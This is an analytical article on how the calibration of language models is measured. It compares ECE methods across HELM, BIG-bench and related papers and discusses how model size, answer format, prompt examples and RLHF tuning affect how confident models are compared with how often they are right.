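*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) scores calibration very differently from HELM, using ten equal-width bins and counting all four options of each MMLU question. Guo and colleagues' 2017 work on image classifiers also used equal-width bins but counted only the top answer.

| Study | Source of confidence | Bins for ECE | Answers in ECE | Other scores |
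|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Class probabilities | 15, equal width | Top answer | |
| Liang and colleagues (HELM) | Token probabilities | 10, equal count | Top answer | Accuracy on the most confident 10%, area under the coverage-accuracy curve |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Token probabilities | 10, equal count | Top answer, but all options in the plotted curves | RMS calibration error, AUROC, Brier score |
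| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Token probabilities, and in later experiments stated confidence | 10, equal width | All options | Brier score |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Stated confidence | 10, equal width | Chosen answer | Brier score, calibration gap |

An ECE of 0.10 in HELM thus means something different from an ECE of 0.10 reported by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. On four-option questions like the one above, their 0.10 would correspond to about 0.20 on the top answer. Comparisons within one study, such as between a base model and its tuned version, don't have this problem.

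HELM uses the same bins as Kadavath and colleagues, and both calculate ECE from the model's top answer, so their ECE values are the easiest to compare, although their prompts and questions differ. The curves that Kadavath and colleagues plot, however, include every answer option, so many of the points come from options to which the model gave a low probability. A curve can lie close to the diagonal at low probabilities while the model is overconfident in its top answers. In that case, the ECE reported with it is the better guide to how far to trust the model's answers.

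Inconsistent names add to the confusion. Kumar and colleagues use "calibration error" for the RMS version and "MCE" for marginal calibration error, which measures each class separately. In Lightning AI's *calibration error*, the documentation for a metrics library, "MCE" means maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. Kumar and colleagues' accompanying software, *uncertainty-calibration 0.1.4* (Kumar, 2022), returns a per-class RMS error by default, so computing the ECE of Guo and colleagues requires a different function.

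## Larger base models are better calibrated on BIG-bench

The BIG-bench collaboration analysed the calibration of a wide range of language models and found that it improves with model size. Kadavath and colleagues report this result and note that the collaboration plotted only each model's top answer. In image research from 2017, by contrast, deeper and wider networks were more overconfident.

Kadavath and colleagues repeated the measurement on four models that shared one design and differed mainly in size.

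### Four models on the same tasks

The four base models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic trained each on 850 billion tokens, about 10% of which were code. The team left out smaller models because they did poorly on many of the tests.

Each model answered all of BIG-bench's multiple-choice tasks in the joint format, with lettered options. ECE fell as the models grew, and the RMS calibration error followed a similar trend. The largest models' calibration curves, which include the probabilities of all the options, were close to the diagonal.

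The worked examples may have helped calibration on BIG-bench, since they came from the same task as the question and could show a model what that task involved. But the large models were still well calibrated on MMLU, where the examples came from all 57 subjects and most had little to do with the question.

They were also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, on QuALITY (questions about long passages) and on LogiQA (logical reasoning). LogiQA was difficult for all four models, but low accuracy doesn't rule out good calibration. TruthfulQA is a harder test of calibration because its wrong options include common misconceptions, which a model trained to imitate human writing might rank highly.

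### The true-or-false version

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model only has to compare the options. It might give "George Washington" a high probability because the other options are absurd. To test whether a model could also judge an answer in isolation, Kadavath and colleagues turned each BIG-bench question into two, one proposing the correct answer and the other a wrong option chosen at random. The prompt asked whether the proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and they used the probability of A as the model's confidence that the answer was correct.

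ECE again fell as model size increased. The 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated except when it was almost certain that an answer was true or false. In those cases it was overconfident, meaning it was wrong more often than its probabilities implied.

The result depends on exactly half of the proposed answers in this test being correct. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to 100 proposed answers to four-option questions, and 80 of them are correct. The other 20 are wrong, and the test included only one of the three wrong options for each question. If it had included all three, about 60 wrong answers would have received 0.8. Only 80 of the 140 answers given 0.8, or 57%, would then have been correct, so the same probabilities would have been badly overconfident.

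### Calibration doesn't follow accuracy from task to task

Kadavath and colleagues also plotted ECE against accuracy for every BIG-bench task and found no noticeable correlation. This result has had less attention than the trend with size. The tasks have different numbers of options, so the team rescaled accuracy to make guessing 0 and a perfect score 1:

normalized accuracy = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance)

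An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.2 on a task with two options and 0.5 on a task with five.

Larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated, but this doesn't imply that each model is best calibrated on the tasks where it is most accurate. Suppose a small model has an accuracy of 50% and an ECE of 0.12 on a history task, and 30% and 0.08 on a logic task. A larger model has 80% and 0.06 on history, and 40% and 0.03 on logic. The larger model is more accurate and better calibrated on both tasks, yet both models are better calibrated on logic, where they are less accurate. A developer therefore can't take high accuracy on a task as a sign that a model's probabilities are reliable there.

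ECE is noisy on tasks with few questions, so chance could hide a weak correlation. But noise doesn't explain all of the differences between tasks, because Kadavath and colleagues show fairly bad calibration on several tasks that have many questions. Calibration is still good across BIG-bench as a whole with these tasks included, partly because overconfidence on one task can cancel underconfidence on another.

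### Newer base models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, object that Kadavath and colleagues tested only one series of models. Open models now allow a broader test. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mainly study how later training affects calibration, but they also measured the calibration of a smaller and a larger base model from each of three families on MMLU. For the last column of the table, they showed each model the four options one at a time and asked whether each was correct, much as in the true-or-false test.

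| Base model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | ECE, judging each option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.171 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.171 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.142 | 0.043 |

With lettered options, ECE improves slightly with size in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 but gets clearly worse in Gemma 3. The Brier score improves in all three families because it also depends on accuracy and discrimination. In Gemma 3, the gains in accuracy and discrimination outweigh the loss in calibration.

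The differences in ECE for Llama and Qwen are probably too small to mean anything. All six accuracies are whole multiples of 1/285 (62.81%, for example, is 179/285), which suggests the test had only 285 questions, five for each MMLU subject. The paper describes its scores as covering all four options, but they look more like top-answer scores. One of its tuned models is right 58% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.42, but a Brier score averaged over all four options couldn't exceed about 0.32 at that accuracy. If the ECE values are also for the top answer, they can be compared with HELM's without doubling. In that case, a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of roughly 0.05 on 285 questions by chance alone. Five of the six models are near that level, and only the larger Gemma, at 0.103, is well above it.

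The last column gives stronger evidence that size can help, at least for Llama, whose ECE falls from 0.191 to 0.027. Gemma's calibration again worsens with size, though both of its models are well calibrated.

Other measurements mostly agree with the trend. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama 1 and Llama 2 base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over seven datasets, the large models with five worked examples in the prompt were the best calibrated. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that calibration improved steadily with size in Llama 2 and in Meta's older OPT models, but with exceptions in Llama 1.

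The gains may also level off as models grow. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including base versions, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Larger models were generally better calibrated, but the 8-billion-parameter model was already competitive with bigger ones. This is weaker support for the BIG-bench finding because the study measured confidence differently. One measure was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response, including brief reasoning, and the other two came from what the model wrote about its certainty.

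Models of similar size can differ in calibration as much as small and large models of one family. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports ECE for three base models on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.095, and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion had 0.070. Gemma 3 with 12 billion was the best calibrated, at 0.044, although a larger Gemma 3 was the worst calibrated on MMLU. Within a family, the larger base model is usually better calibrated, but size is a poor guide to how a model compares with a smaller one from another developer, or how well calibrated it will be on a given dataset.

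### Two ways for the error to fall

An overconfident model's ECE falls if its accuracy rises towards its confidence or its confidence drops towards its accuracy. Either change could contribute to the lower ECE of larger models, and the two have different implications.

Zhu and colleagues tested Pythia, a suite of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same text in the same order. All eight did only slightly better than guessing on MMLU, but ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models' confidence moved into a lower and narrower range. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models are "more aware of their own capability", but a simpler explanation fits the results equally well. A model that is only guessing is still well calibrated if it spreads its probability almost evenly over the four answer letters.

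Larger models can also have lower ECE only because they are more accurate. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) measured the confidence that small models state in their output text. The median was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and dataset. Stated confidence hardly changed with size, and ECE fell because the larger models were right more often.

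*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) tried to separate the two effects, again with stated confidence. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters had an accuracy of 49.0% and an ECE of 0.448, while the 72-billion-parameter version had 71.6% and 0.230. Each of three methods of controlling for accuracy shrank the 0.218 gap in ECE to 0.03 or less, so the larger model's advantage was almost entirely a matter of accuracy. The gap between Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters started at 0.288 and stayed at 0.15 or more under the same controls, so at least half of it remained.

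Kadavath and colleagues did not make this correction, and their larger models were also more accurate. Their comparison across tasks is some evidence that accuracy isn't the whole explanation, since if every model had a fixed level of confidence, ECE would tend to be lower on easier tasks. They saw no obvious causal connection between accuracy and calibration.

### What size stands for

A larger model has more parameters and usually gets more training computation too. With the amount of text held fixed, training computation grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count, so Anthropic's largest model used about 65 times as much as its smallest. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor the Pythia results can show whether the extra parameters or the extra computation improved calibration.

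Longer training can have a similar effect even when model size is fixed. Zhu and colleagues followed a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters through its training. Its ECE on MMLU kept falling although its accuracy hardly rose. ECE went up again only in the last saved version, possibly because of overfitting.

The effect of size also depends on what the model has to predict. When predicting the next token of ordinary text, all the Pythia models had an ECE below 0.1, and the smallest was nearly as well calibrated as the largest. Size mattered much more when the token began a name or other entity in a Wikipedia passage, which often takes factual knowledge to predict. This makes sense if even small models learn how often common words follow each other, while only larger ones learn many facts.

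Outside short-answer tests, the benefit of size can almost disappear. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studied a different kind of calibration, in which a model's average uncertainty at each step of its own writing should match its average prediction error on human text. In longer texts, base models' uncertainty was much higher than their error, and the gap widened as the text went on. The gap shrank so slowly with scale that reducing it tenfold would take about ten billion times as much training data. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that size also hardly matters when researchers estimate confidence by sampling many answers to an open question.

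### Knowledge or letters

A small model can fail a multiple-choice question with lettered options because it hasn't learned the answer, or because it can't connect the answer to its letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls the ability to make this connection symbol binding, and found that it varied greatly between models. If larger models are better at symbol binding, the improvement in calibration with size on BIG-bench could be largely due to the question format.

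In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) designed a test that requires almost no knowledge. A prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. Every model they tested, including some with only 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, got all the questions right when it could write the colour itself. When the models had to answer with a letter, many were perfect or nearly perfect, but some were not, and those failures must come from the format. The models that passed still made many mistakes on MMLU and HellaSwag because the questions are difficult.

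A model with poor symbol binding can still be well calibrated. Suppose two models can't connect letters to answers and are right 25% of the time. One gives A a probability of 60% on every question, so its ECE is 0.35. The other gives each letter about 25%, so its ECE is close to 0. Larger Pythia models may have become more like the second model without getting any better at connecting letters to answers.

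He and colleagues describe a related problem that makes a model look underconfident. They split the probability of a lettered answer into two factors:

P(answer) = P(answer, given a lettered reply) × P(lettered reply)

If a model has a 20% chance of replying with a letter and chooses B 90% of the time when it does, the probability of B is 0.18. Without worked examples, the base Llama models often put little total probability on the letters, so their confidence was too low. With five examples, the total rose and calibration improved sharply, especially in the large models. He and colleagues therefore assume that a base model's choice among the letters is well calibrated once it is clear that the reply should be a letter. Renormalizing over the letters also removes the effect of a low total, but it doesn't help if the model has failed to connect the letters to the options.

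Letters probably account for part of the size trend, but not all of it. The BIG-bench collaboration presumably used the benchmark's default format, which has no letters, when it first found that calibration improves with size. Pythia's predictions of names in Wikipedia text didn't involve letters either, and the larger models were more accurate and better calibrated on that task.

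## HELM: accuracy and calibration can rise together or pull apart

On BIG-bench, larger models were usually both more accurate and better calibrated. HELM compared models from many developers on one scenario at a time, and found that the relation between accuracy and calibration varied by scenario. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, which asks models to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. Liang and colleagues found this difference striking because they had chosen both datasets to test common sense.

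### How HELM measured confidence

In most of the 14 scenarios where HELM measures calibration, the model writes its own answer, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to that answer.

| What the model does | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Writes a short answer | NaturalQuestions (with and without a passage to read), NarrativeQA, QuAC, BoolQ |
| Writes a label, such as "Positive" | IMDB, CivilComments, RAFT |
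| Picks a lettered option | MMLU, TruthfulQA |
| Answers yes or no to whether a passage answers a query | MS MARCO (two versions) |
| No default format listed | HellaSwag, OpenBookQA |

For short answers, HELM has the model always output its most probable next token. The natural measure of confidence in the whole answer is then the product of the token probabilities. As in the separate format, this measure leaves out the probability of other correct wordings, so it can understate the model's confidence.

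Marking can have the opposite effect. HELM's accuracy score for written answers is often F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, but calibration error requires each answer to be right or wrong. If the reference answer is "New York", then "New York City" gets an F1 of 0.8, but strict marking would count it as wrong. A model that often adds a harmless word would then look overconfident. This makes ECE harder to interpret for written answers than for multiple-choice ones.

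In the two MS MARCO scenarios, HELM ranks passages by the model's probability of "Yes". The ranking depends only on the order of these probabilities, so strictly it requires discrimination, although Liang and colleagues write that it requires a strong degree of calibration.

### Opposite results on similar datasets

For each scenario, Liang and colleagues calculated the correlation between accuracy and calibration across the models, where 1 indicates a perfect positive linear relationship. On OpenBookQA, more accurate models tended to be better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8 between accuracy and good calibration. On HellaSwag, more accurate models tended to be worse calibrated, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error. Correlations based on the models' ranks were largely similar.

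The two most accurate models on HellaSwag were OpenAI's text-davinci-002, at 81.5%, and Cohere's largest model, at 81.1%. Their ECEs were 0.286 and 0.341, very high for such accurate models. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the Cohere model had an ECE of only 0.06.

On CivilComments, where models label reader comments as toxic or not, Liang and colleagues describe every model as poorly calibrated, with ECEs of at least 0.40. Many models were barely more accurate than guessing, but the more accurate ones had lower calibration error. On IMDB film reviews, nine models were about 95% accurate, and most of these were fairly well calibrated.

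The HellaSwag correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. It covers 20 of HELM's 30 models, because HELM tested its two code models only on reasoning tasks, could not score five others on HellaSwag, and had faulty probabilities for AI21 Labs' three. With 20 independent models, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.94, well above zero. The models aren't independent, though, since 12 of the 20 come from OpenAI or Cohere and many of those differ mainly in size.

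### Accurate models can be underconfident

A high ECE is often taken as a sign of overconfidence, but HELM's own figures show that some of its most accurate models were underconfident. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a model can be overconfident only to the extent that it makes mistakes. If it is right 95% of the time, overconfidence can add at most 0.05 to its ECE, and anything above that must come from underconfidence:

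underconfident part of ECE ≥ ECE − (1 − accuracy)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the results that Liang and colleagues report.

| Scenario and model | Accuracy | ECE | Minimum from underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, text-davinci-002 | 81.5% | 0.286 | 0.10 |
| HellaSwag, Cohere's largest | 81.1% | 0.341 | 0.15 |
| IMDB, GLM (Tsinghua University) | 95.5% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
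| IMDB, BLOOM (BigScience) | about 95% | 0.353 | 0.30 |
| IMDB, YaLM (Yandex) | 83.6% | 0.418 | 0.25 |

HELM couldn't score five models on HellaSwag, including GLM and YaLM but not BLOOM, because it lacked usable probabilities for them. The IMDB values for GLM and YaLM therefore call for some caution.

The true amounts are probably much larger than these minimums. A model would reach the minimum on HellaSwag only if it was completely sure of all its wrong answers and unsure only of right ones. If underconfidence accounts for the whole calibration error, average confidence was about 0.53 for text-davinci-002 and 0.47 for the Cohere model, although both answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

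This suggests an explanation for the opposite correlations. Suppose every model has an average confidence of 0.5 on every dataset. On a hard dataset, three models have accuracies of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. On an easier dataset, their accuracies are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so the gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. More accurate models are therefore better calibrated on the hard dataset and worse calibrated on the easier one.

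HellaSwag fits the second case. CivilComments looks more like a group of overconfident models, because calibration error fell as accuracy rose. But the reported minimum of 0.40 doesn't quite fit. Text-davinci-002 was right 66.8% of the time on CivilComments, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.332 of its ECE. Either it was also underconfident on some comments or the 0.40 is only approximate. For OpenBookQA, a correlation alone can't show whether the models were overconfident.

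The scoring method is probably why accurate models have such low confidence on HellaSwag. HELM's main results for HellaSwag almost certainly come from the separate format, in which the model scores each ending on its own. Liang and colleagues name HellaSwag as a scenario that requires probabilities, which choosing a lettered answer wouldn't. Also, several models scored around 80% in the main results, while OPT did little better than guessing with lettered options.

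HELM probably also normalized for length. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests, the largest GPT-3 came close to 80% on HellaSwag only with length normalization, which brings the probabilities of long options closer together. Suppose each of four endings has 20 tokens, with an average token probability (the geometric mean) of 0.14 for the best ending and 0.08 for each of the others. Multiplying the token probabilities and renormalizing gives the best ending a confidence above 99.9%. With length normalization, its confidence is 0.14/(0.14 + 3 × 0.08), or 37%. The ranking of the endings is the same, so accuracy doesn't suffer, but the measured confidence is far lower than the model's original probabilities imply.

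If this is right, the HellaSwag result reflects how HELM turned probabilities into confidence more than what the models knew. Liang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Rescoring HellaSwag without length normalization and comparing the correlations would test it.

### Format, training and model family

HELM tested only one of these explanations, the effect of format, and only in part. In its six-model comparison, accuracy and calibration on HellaSwag improved together when only the format changed, but moved in opposite directions on the same questions when the model changed.

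Bommasani and colleagues write that the prompting strategy can change the relation between accuracy and calibration. This is plausible, given how much the format affects both. But the correlations for HellaSwag and OpenBookQA come from different questions and possibly different formats, so we can't tell from them whether the questions or the format caused the difference. A proper test would be to run all the models on both datasets in both formats and calculate the four correlations.

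The few models with instruction tuning or RLHF may also have distorted the correlations. These models were among the most accurate, so poor calibration in them alone could make accuracy and calibration error appear to rise together. The HellaSwag results give little support to this idea, since text-davinci-002 was slightly more accurate than Cohere's largest model and had a lower ECE. However, Cohere didn't disclose how it trained its models, so this may not be a comparison of a tuned model with a base model. HELM doesn't report what the correlations would be without the tuned models.

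Calibration can differ between model families even when size and accuracy are about the same. OPT and BLOOM are both base models with about 175 billion parameters, and both were right about 95% of the time on IMDB. Liang and colleagues count OPT among the fairly well-calibrated models on that task, while BLOOM had an ECE of 0.353. BLOOM's training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and OPT's was mostly English, but HELM provides no evidence that this caused the difference in calibration.

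A narrow range of accuracy can also make a correlation misleading. On IMDB, the small differences between the nine models near 95% accuracy can't account for large differences in ECE, and one unusual model like BLOOM could change the correlation a lot. Even on HellaSwag, where the correlation is strong, the top two models differ by 0.4 percentage points in accuracy and 0.055 in ECE. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which of two good models is better calibrated.

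IMDB's easy questions also help calibration scores. A model that is right 95% of the time has an ECE of only 0.05 even if its confidence is always 1. A low ECE on IMDB is therefore weaker evidence that a model recognizes its mistakes than the same ECE on a harder test.

### Robustness, fairness and win rates

HELM found that models that were more robust and fairer could be less well calibrated, which Liang and colleagues call counter-intuitive. It is less surprising given that HELM measures both robustness and fairness by altering the text and recording the model's accuracy on the worst version. For robustness, it puts the text in lower case, adds extra spaces and misspells about one word in ten. For fairness, it makes changes such as swapping names and pronouns or replacing words with African American English equivalents.

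Both scores are therefore kinds of accuracy, and across HELM's scenarios they correlate very strongly with ordinary accuracy. If accurate models are poorly calibrated on HellaSwag, robust and fair models will usually be poorly calibrated there too. The finding is not evidence that making a model more robust or fairer harms its calibration. It also doesn't show whether a model becomes less confident when typos make it less accurate, which matters more to users. On HellaSwag, the fairness changes lowered the accuracy of Cohere's largest model by about 15 percentage points. If its confidence had stayed the same, it would have become much less underconfident, so its ECE would have improved even though its answers got worse.

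HELM also compares models by win rate. A model's win rate on a metric is the share of its head-to-head comparisons with other models, across all scenarios, in which it has the higher value. Text-davinci-002 had the higher accuracy in more than 90% of its comparisons. For calibration, HELM compares ECE, so a high win rate means the model was usually the worse calibrated of the two.

The discussion of these win rates covers accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias and toxicity, but not calibration. Liang and colleagues also do not mention calibration among the benefits they attribute to instruction tuning. They note that text-davinci-002 came first in accuracy, robustness and fairness, and that Anthropic's model was in the top three for each.

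A win rate is a crude summary of calibration because it counts a difference of 0.001 in ECE the same as a difference of 0.3. It also averages over scenarios in which accuracy and calibration are related in opposite ways, so a model in the middle of the ranking could be very well calibrated on half of the scenarios and very badly calibrated on the other half. The ECE on the scenario closest to the intended use is much more informative for someone choosing a model.

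### Why HELM doesn't contradict BIG-bench

The BIG-bench result comes from comparing larger and smaller models on many tasks. Kadavath and colleagues' version comes from comparing four sizes of one model, and HELM's correlations come from comparing models from different families on a single scenario. In the invented example below, larger models are better calibrated within each family, but more accurate models are worse calibrated overall.

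| Family | Small model, accuracy | Small model, ECE | Large model, accuracy | Large model, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 0.08 | 46% | 0.05 |
| Y | 60% | 0.18 | 66% | 0.15 |
| Z | 74% | 0.28 | 80% | 0.25 |

In every family, the large model is more accurate and has a lower ECE than the small one. Across all six models, however, the correlation between accuracy and ECE is 0.92, because the more accurate families are much worse calibrated. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

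HELM's models differ in many ways besides size, so the paradox is possible there. Liang and colleagues found that larger models were reliably more accurate within a family, but that across all models, size did not predict accuracy well in any scenario. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was about as accurate in most scenarios as Microsoft and NVIDIA's TNLG, which has 530 billion parameters. HELM tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and four sizes of Cohere's model, so its data could be used to check whether calibration improved with size within each family. Liang and colleagues don't make this comparison in their discussion of calibration.

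HellaSwag may not follow the invented pattern. Most of the 20 models in that correlation belong to families with several sizes, and the larger models are more accurate. If length normalization kept every model's confidence low, the larger models in each family would also have been more underconfident than the smaller ones. HellaSwag would then be a real exception to the BIG-bench trend rather than the result of a paradox.

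Even so, the two benchmarks' results would be compatible. A trend across a collection of tasks doesn't have to hold for each one, and Kadavath and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration across BIG-bench tasks. They also used lettered options, which avoid the problem of long endings. The BIG-bench finding supports the claim that larger base models tend to be better calibrated on varied multiple-choice questions. HELM's results show that this claim can't be extended to every dataset and scoring method, or used to choose between models from different developers.

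### Adding examples to the prompt

Changing only the prompt can also make a single model more accurate but less well calibrated. Worked examples in the prompt usually improve accuracy. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang (2024) measured accuracy and calibration on language understanding and reasoning tasks as the number of examples grew. Calibration got worse at first and then improved, and miscalibration was most common with few examples. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) reports that accuracy generally rises with more examples, while ECE changes erratically and sometimes increases.

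A likely reason is that a model learns the form of the answer from the first examples faster than it learns the task. Suppose a model must label reviews as positive or negative. Without examples, its accuracy is 60% and its average confidence is 0.55, because some of its probability is on words that aren't labels. After one example, almost all of its probability is on the two labels. Its accuracy rises to 70%, but its average confidence rises to 0.90. After eight examples, its accuracy is 82% and its average confidence is 0.88. Accuracy improves at each step, while the gap between accuracy and confidence goes from 0.05 to 0.20 and back to 0.06.

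Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration on BIG-bench was better with five examples than with none. Error could still rise temporarily in between, since comparing zero with five doesn't show what happens at one or two. HELM usually puts five examples in the prompt, and because calibration error changes unevenly as examples are added, each ECE it reports describes a model only at the number of examples used. Two models could swap places in a calibration ranking if the prompt had two examples or ten.

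Recalibration can reduce the problem. Zhang found that a scaling-binning calibrator, which fits a smooth correction to a model's confidence and then groups the corrected values, consistently lowered calibration error. Recalibration ordinarily requires extra questions with known answers, but *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* proposes using the examples already in the prompt. The model reads these in order and assigns probabilities to the possible labels for each example before it reaches the correct one, so its predictions can be checked. Ordinary corrections such as temperature scaling are unreliable when fitted to these predictions, because there are few examples and each prediction depends on the ones before it. The paper therefore proposes training one calibrator in advance that can use these predictions for any model and classification task.

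### Fewer benchmarks and developers report calibration

HELM's first version treated calibration as one of seven kinds of metric that every model should be measured on. Its successor HELM Lite, a smaller set of ten scenarios, puts the emphasis back on accuracy. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (Hasan, Babar and colleagues, 2025) lists HELM Lite's main metric for each scenario. These metrics all measure answer quality, and they include exact match, F1 and, for translation, overlap with a reference text. HELM's detailed records may still contain calibration data, but the main scores don't measure it.

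Limited access to token probabilities is probably part of the reason. HELM relied on these probabilities in 2022, but most commercial models no longer provide them. As of May 2025, the best models on HELM Lite's scenarios were mostly commercial chat models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

Developers can always read their own models' probabilities, so lack of access can't explain why they don't report calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model families. Six of these families, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, have downloadable weights, so outsiders can measure their calibration too. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included calibration, but later releases did not. The two researchers describe their review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

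They blame convention. Any benchmark that marks answers as right or wrong needs only a confidence for each answer to produce a calibration score, so they want leaderboards to add a column for that score and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in method. This is a modest demand for multiple-choice and short-answer tests. The HELM results suggest that the column would need a note on how the confidence was obtained, because a change of format alone can make a well-calibrated model badly calibrated.

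Such a column would also be open to the same abuse as accuracy. Hasan and colleagues trained small models directly on HELM Lite's public test questions. One of them, with only six layers, scored 89.7% on MMLU, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the leaderboard, but less than 3% on each of the nine other scenarios. Hasan and colleagues did not measure calibration, but a model that has memorized the answers can be right nearly every time with a confidence close to 1, which also gives it an excellent ECE. If some models have seen a test's questions in training and others haven't, accuracy and calibration may appear to improve together for that reason alone.

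## Calibration after instruction tuning and RLHF

BIG-bench and HELM mostly tested base models, but the models that most people use have had further training. Since 2022, researchers comparing base models with their tuned versions have nearly always found the tuned versions overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The degree of overconfidence depends on the model family and the training method, and in a few cases tuning preserved or improved calibration.

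### One temperature corrects an RLHF model

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues briefly compared calibration before and after RLHF. They tested models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, starting from the base models that were well calibrated on BIG-bench. The RLHF models looked very badly calibrated, but temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

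A language model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T before the conversion:

probability of option i = exp(zᵢ/T) / (sum over all options j of exp(zⱼ/T))

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. Someone who has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and renormalizing.

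Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. Temperature scaling with T = 2.5 raises each probability to the power 0.4, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Since 0.97^0.4 is 0.988 and 0.01^0.4 is 0.158, the top option's probability falls to 0.988/(0.988 + 3 × 0.158), or about 0.68, and the others rise to about 0.11 each. The top option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

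Kadavath and colleagues used the same temperature for all three evaluations, and it worked on each. This suggests that RLHF had sharpened the probabilities by a similar factor in all of them, much as running the base model at a temperature of 0.4 would. They mention a similar pattern in earlier work at Anthropic, where RLHF models scored about the same on a gender bias test as a base model at a lower temperature. But they ran only a quick experiment on one kind of RLHF training, and they warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

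### GPT-4 and other chat models in 2023

OpenAI found the same contrast in GPT-4. On a subset of MMLU, the base model's confidence generally matched its chance of being right, and post-training made calibration significantly worse. OpenAI's plots, like those of Kadavath and colleagues, include all the answer options. Although post-training hurt calibration on MMLU, RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA. OpenAI compared the model only before and after post-training, so the results don't show which step made calibration worse.

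The same probability can correspond to very different accuracy in different models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Because the models are from different generations, this comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning.

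*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested five chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, comparing their probabilities with the confidence they stated when asked. GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its probabilities, even after temperature scaling was applied to the probabilities.

### Which stage of training does the harm

He and colleagues also tested Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, which are tuned versions of the Llama base models in their study. On average across their datasets, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. Tuning made small models more accurate, but this advantage shrank or reversed in larger models, while the calibration gap remained. Worked examples in the prompt had helped the base models but barely changed the tuned models' calibration.

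Post-training usually has two stages. The first is instruction tuning, often called supervised fine-tuning. The second trains the model on people's preferences between responses. It uses either reinforcement learning, often with the PPO algorithm, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

He et al. measured calibration after each stage of two open training pipelines. In AlpacaFarm, which starts from Llama 1, the model's confidence on MMLU rose during instruction tuning and again during PPO. In Zephyr, which starts from the Mistral base model, confidence didn't change during instruction tuning but rose sharply during DPO. The instruction-tuned Mistral was the only tuned model in the study that stayed as well calibrated as its base model.

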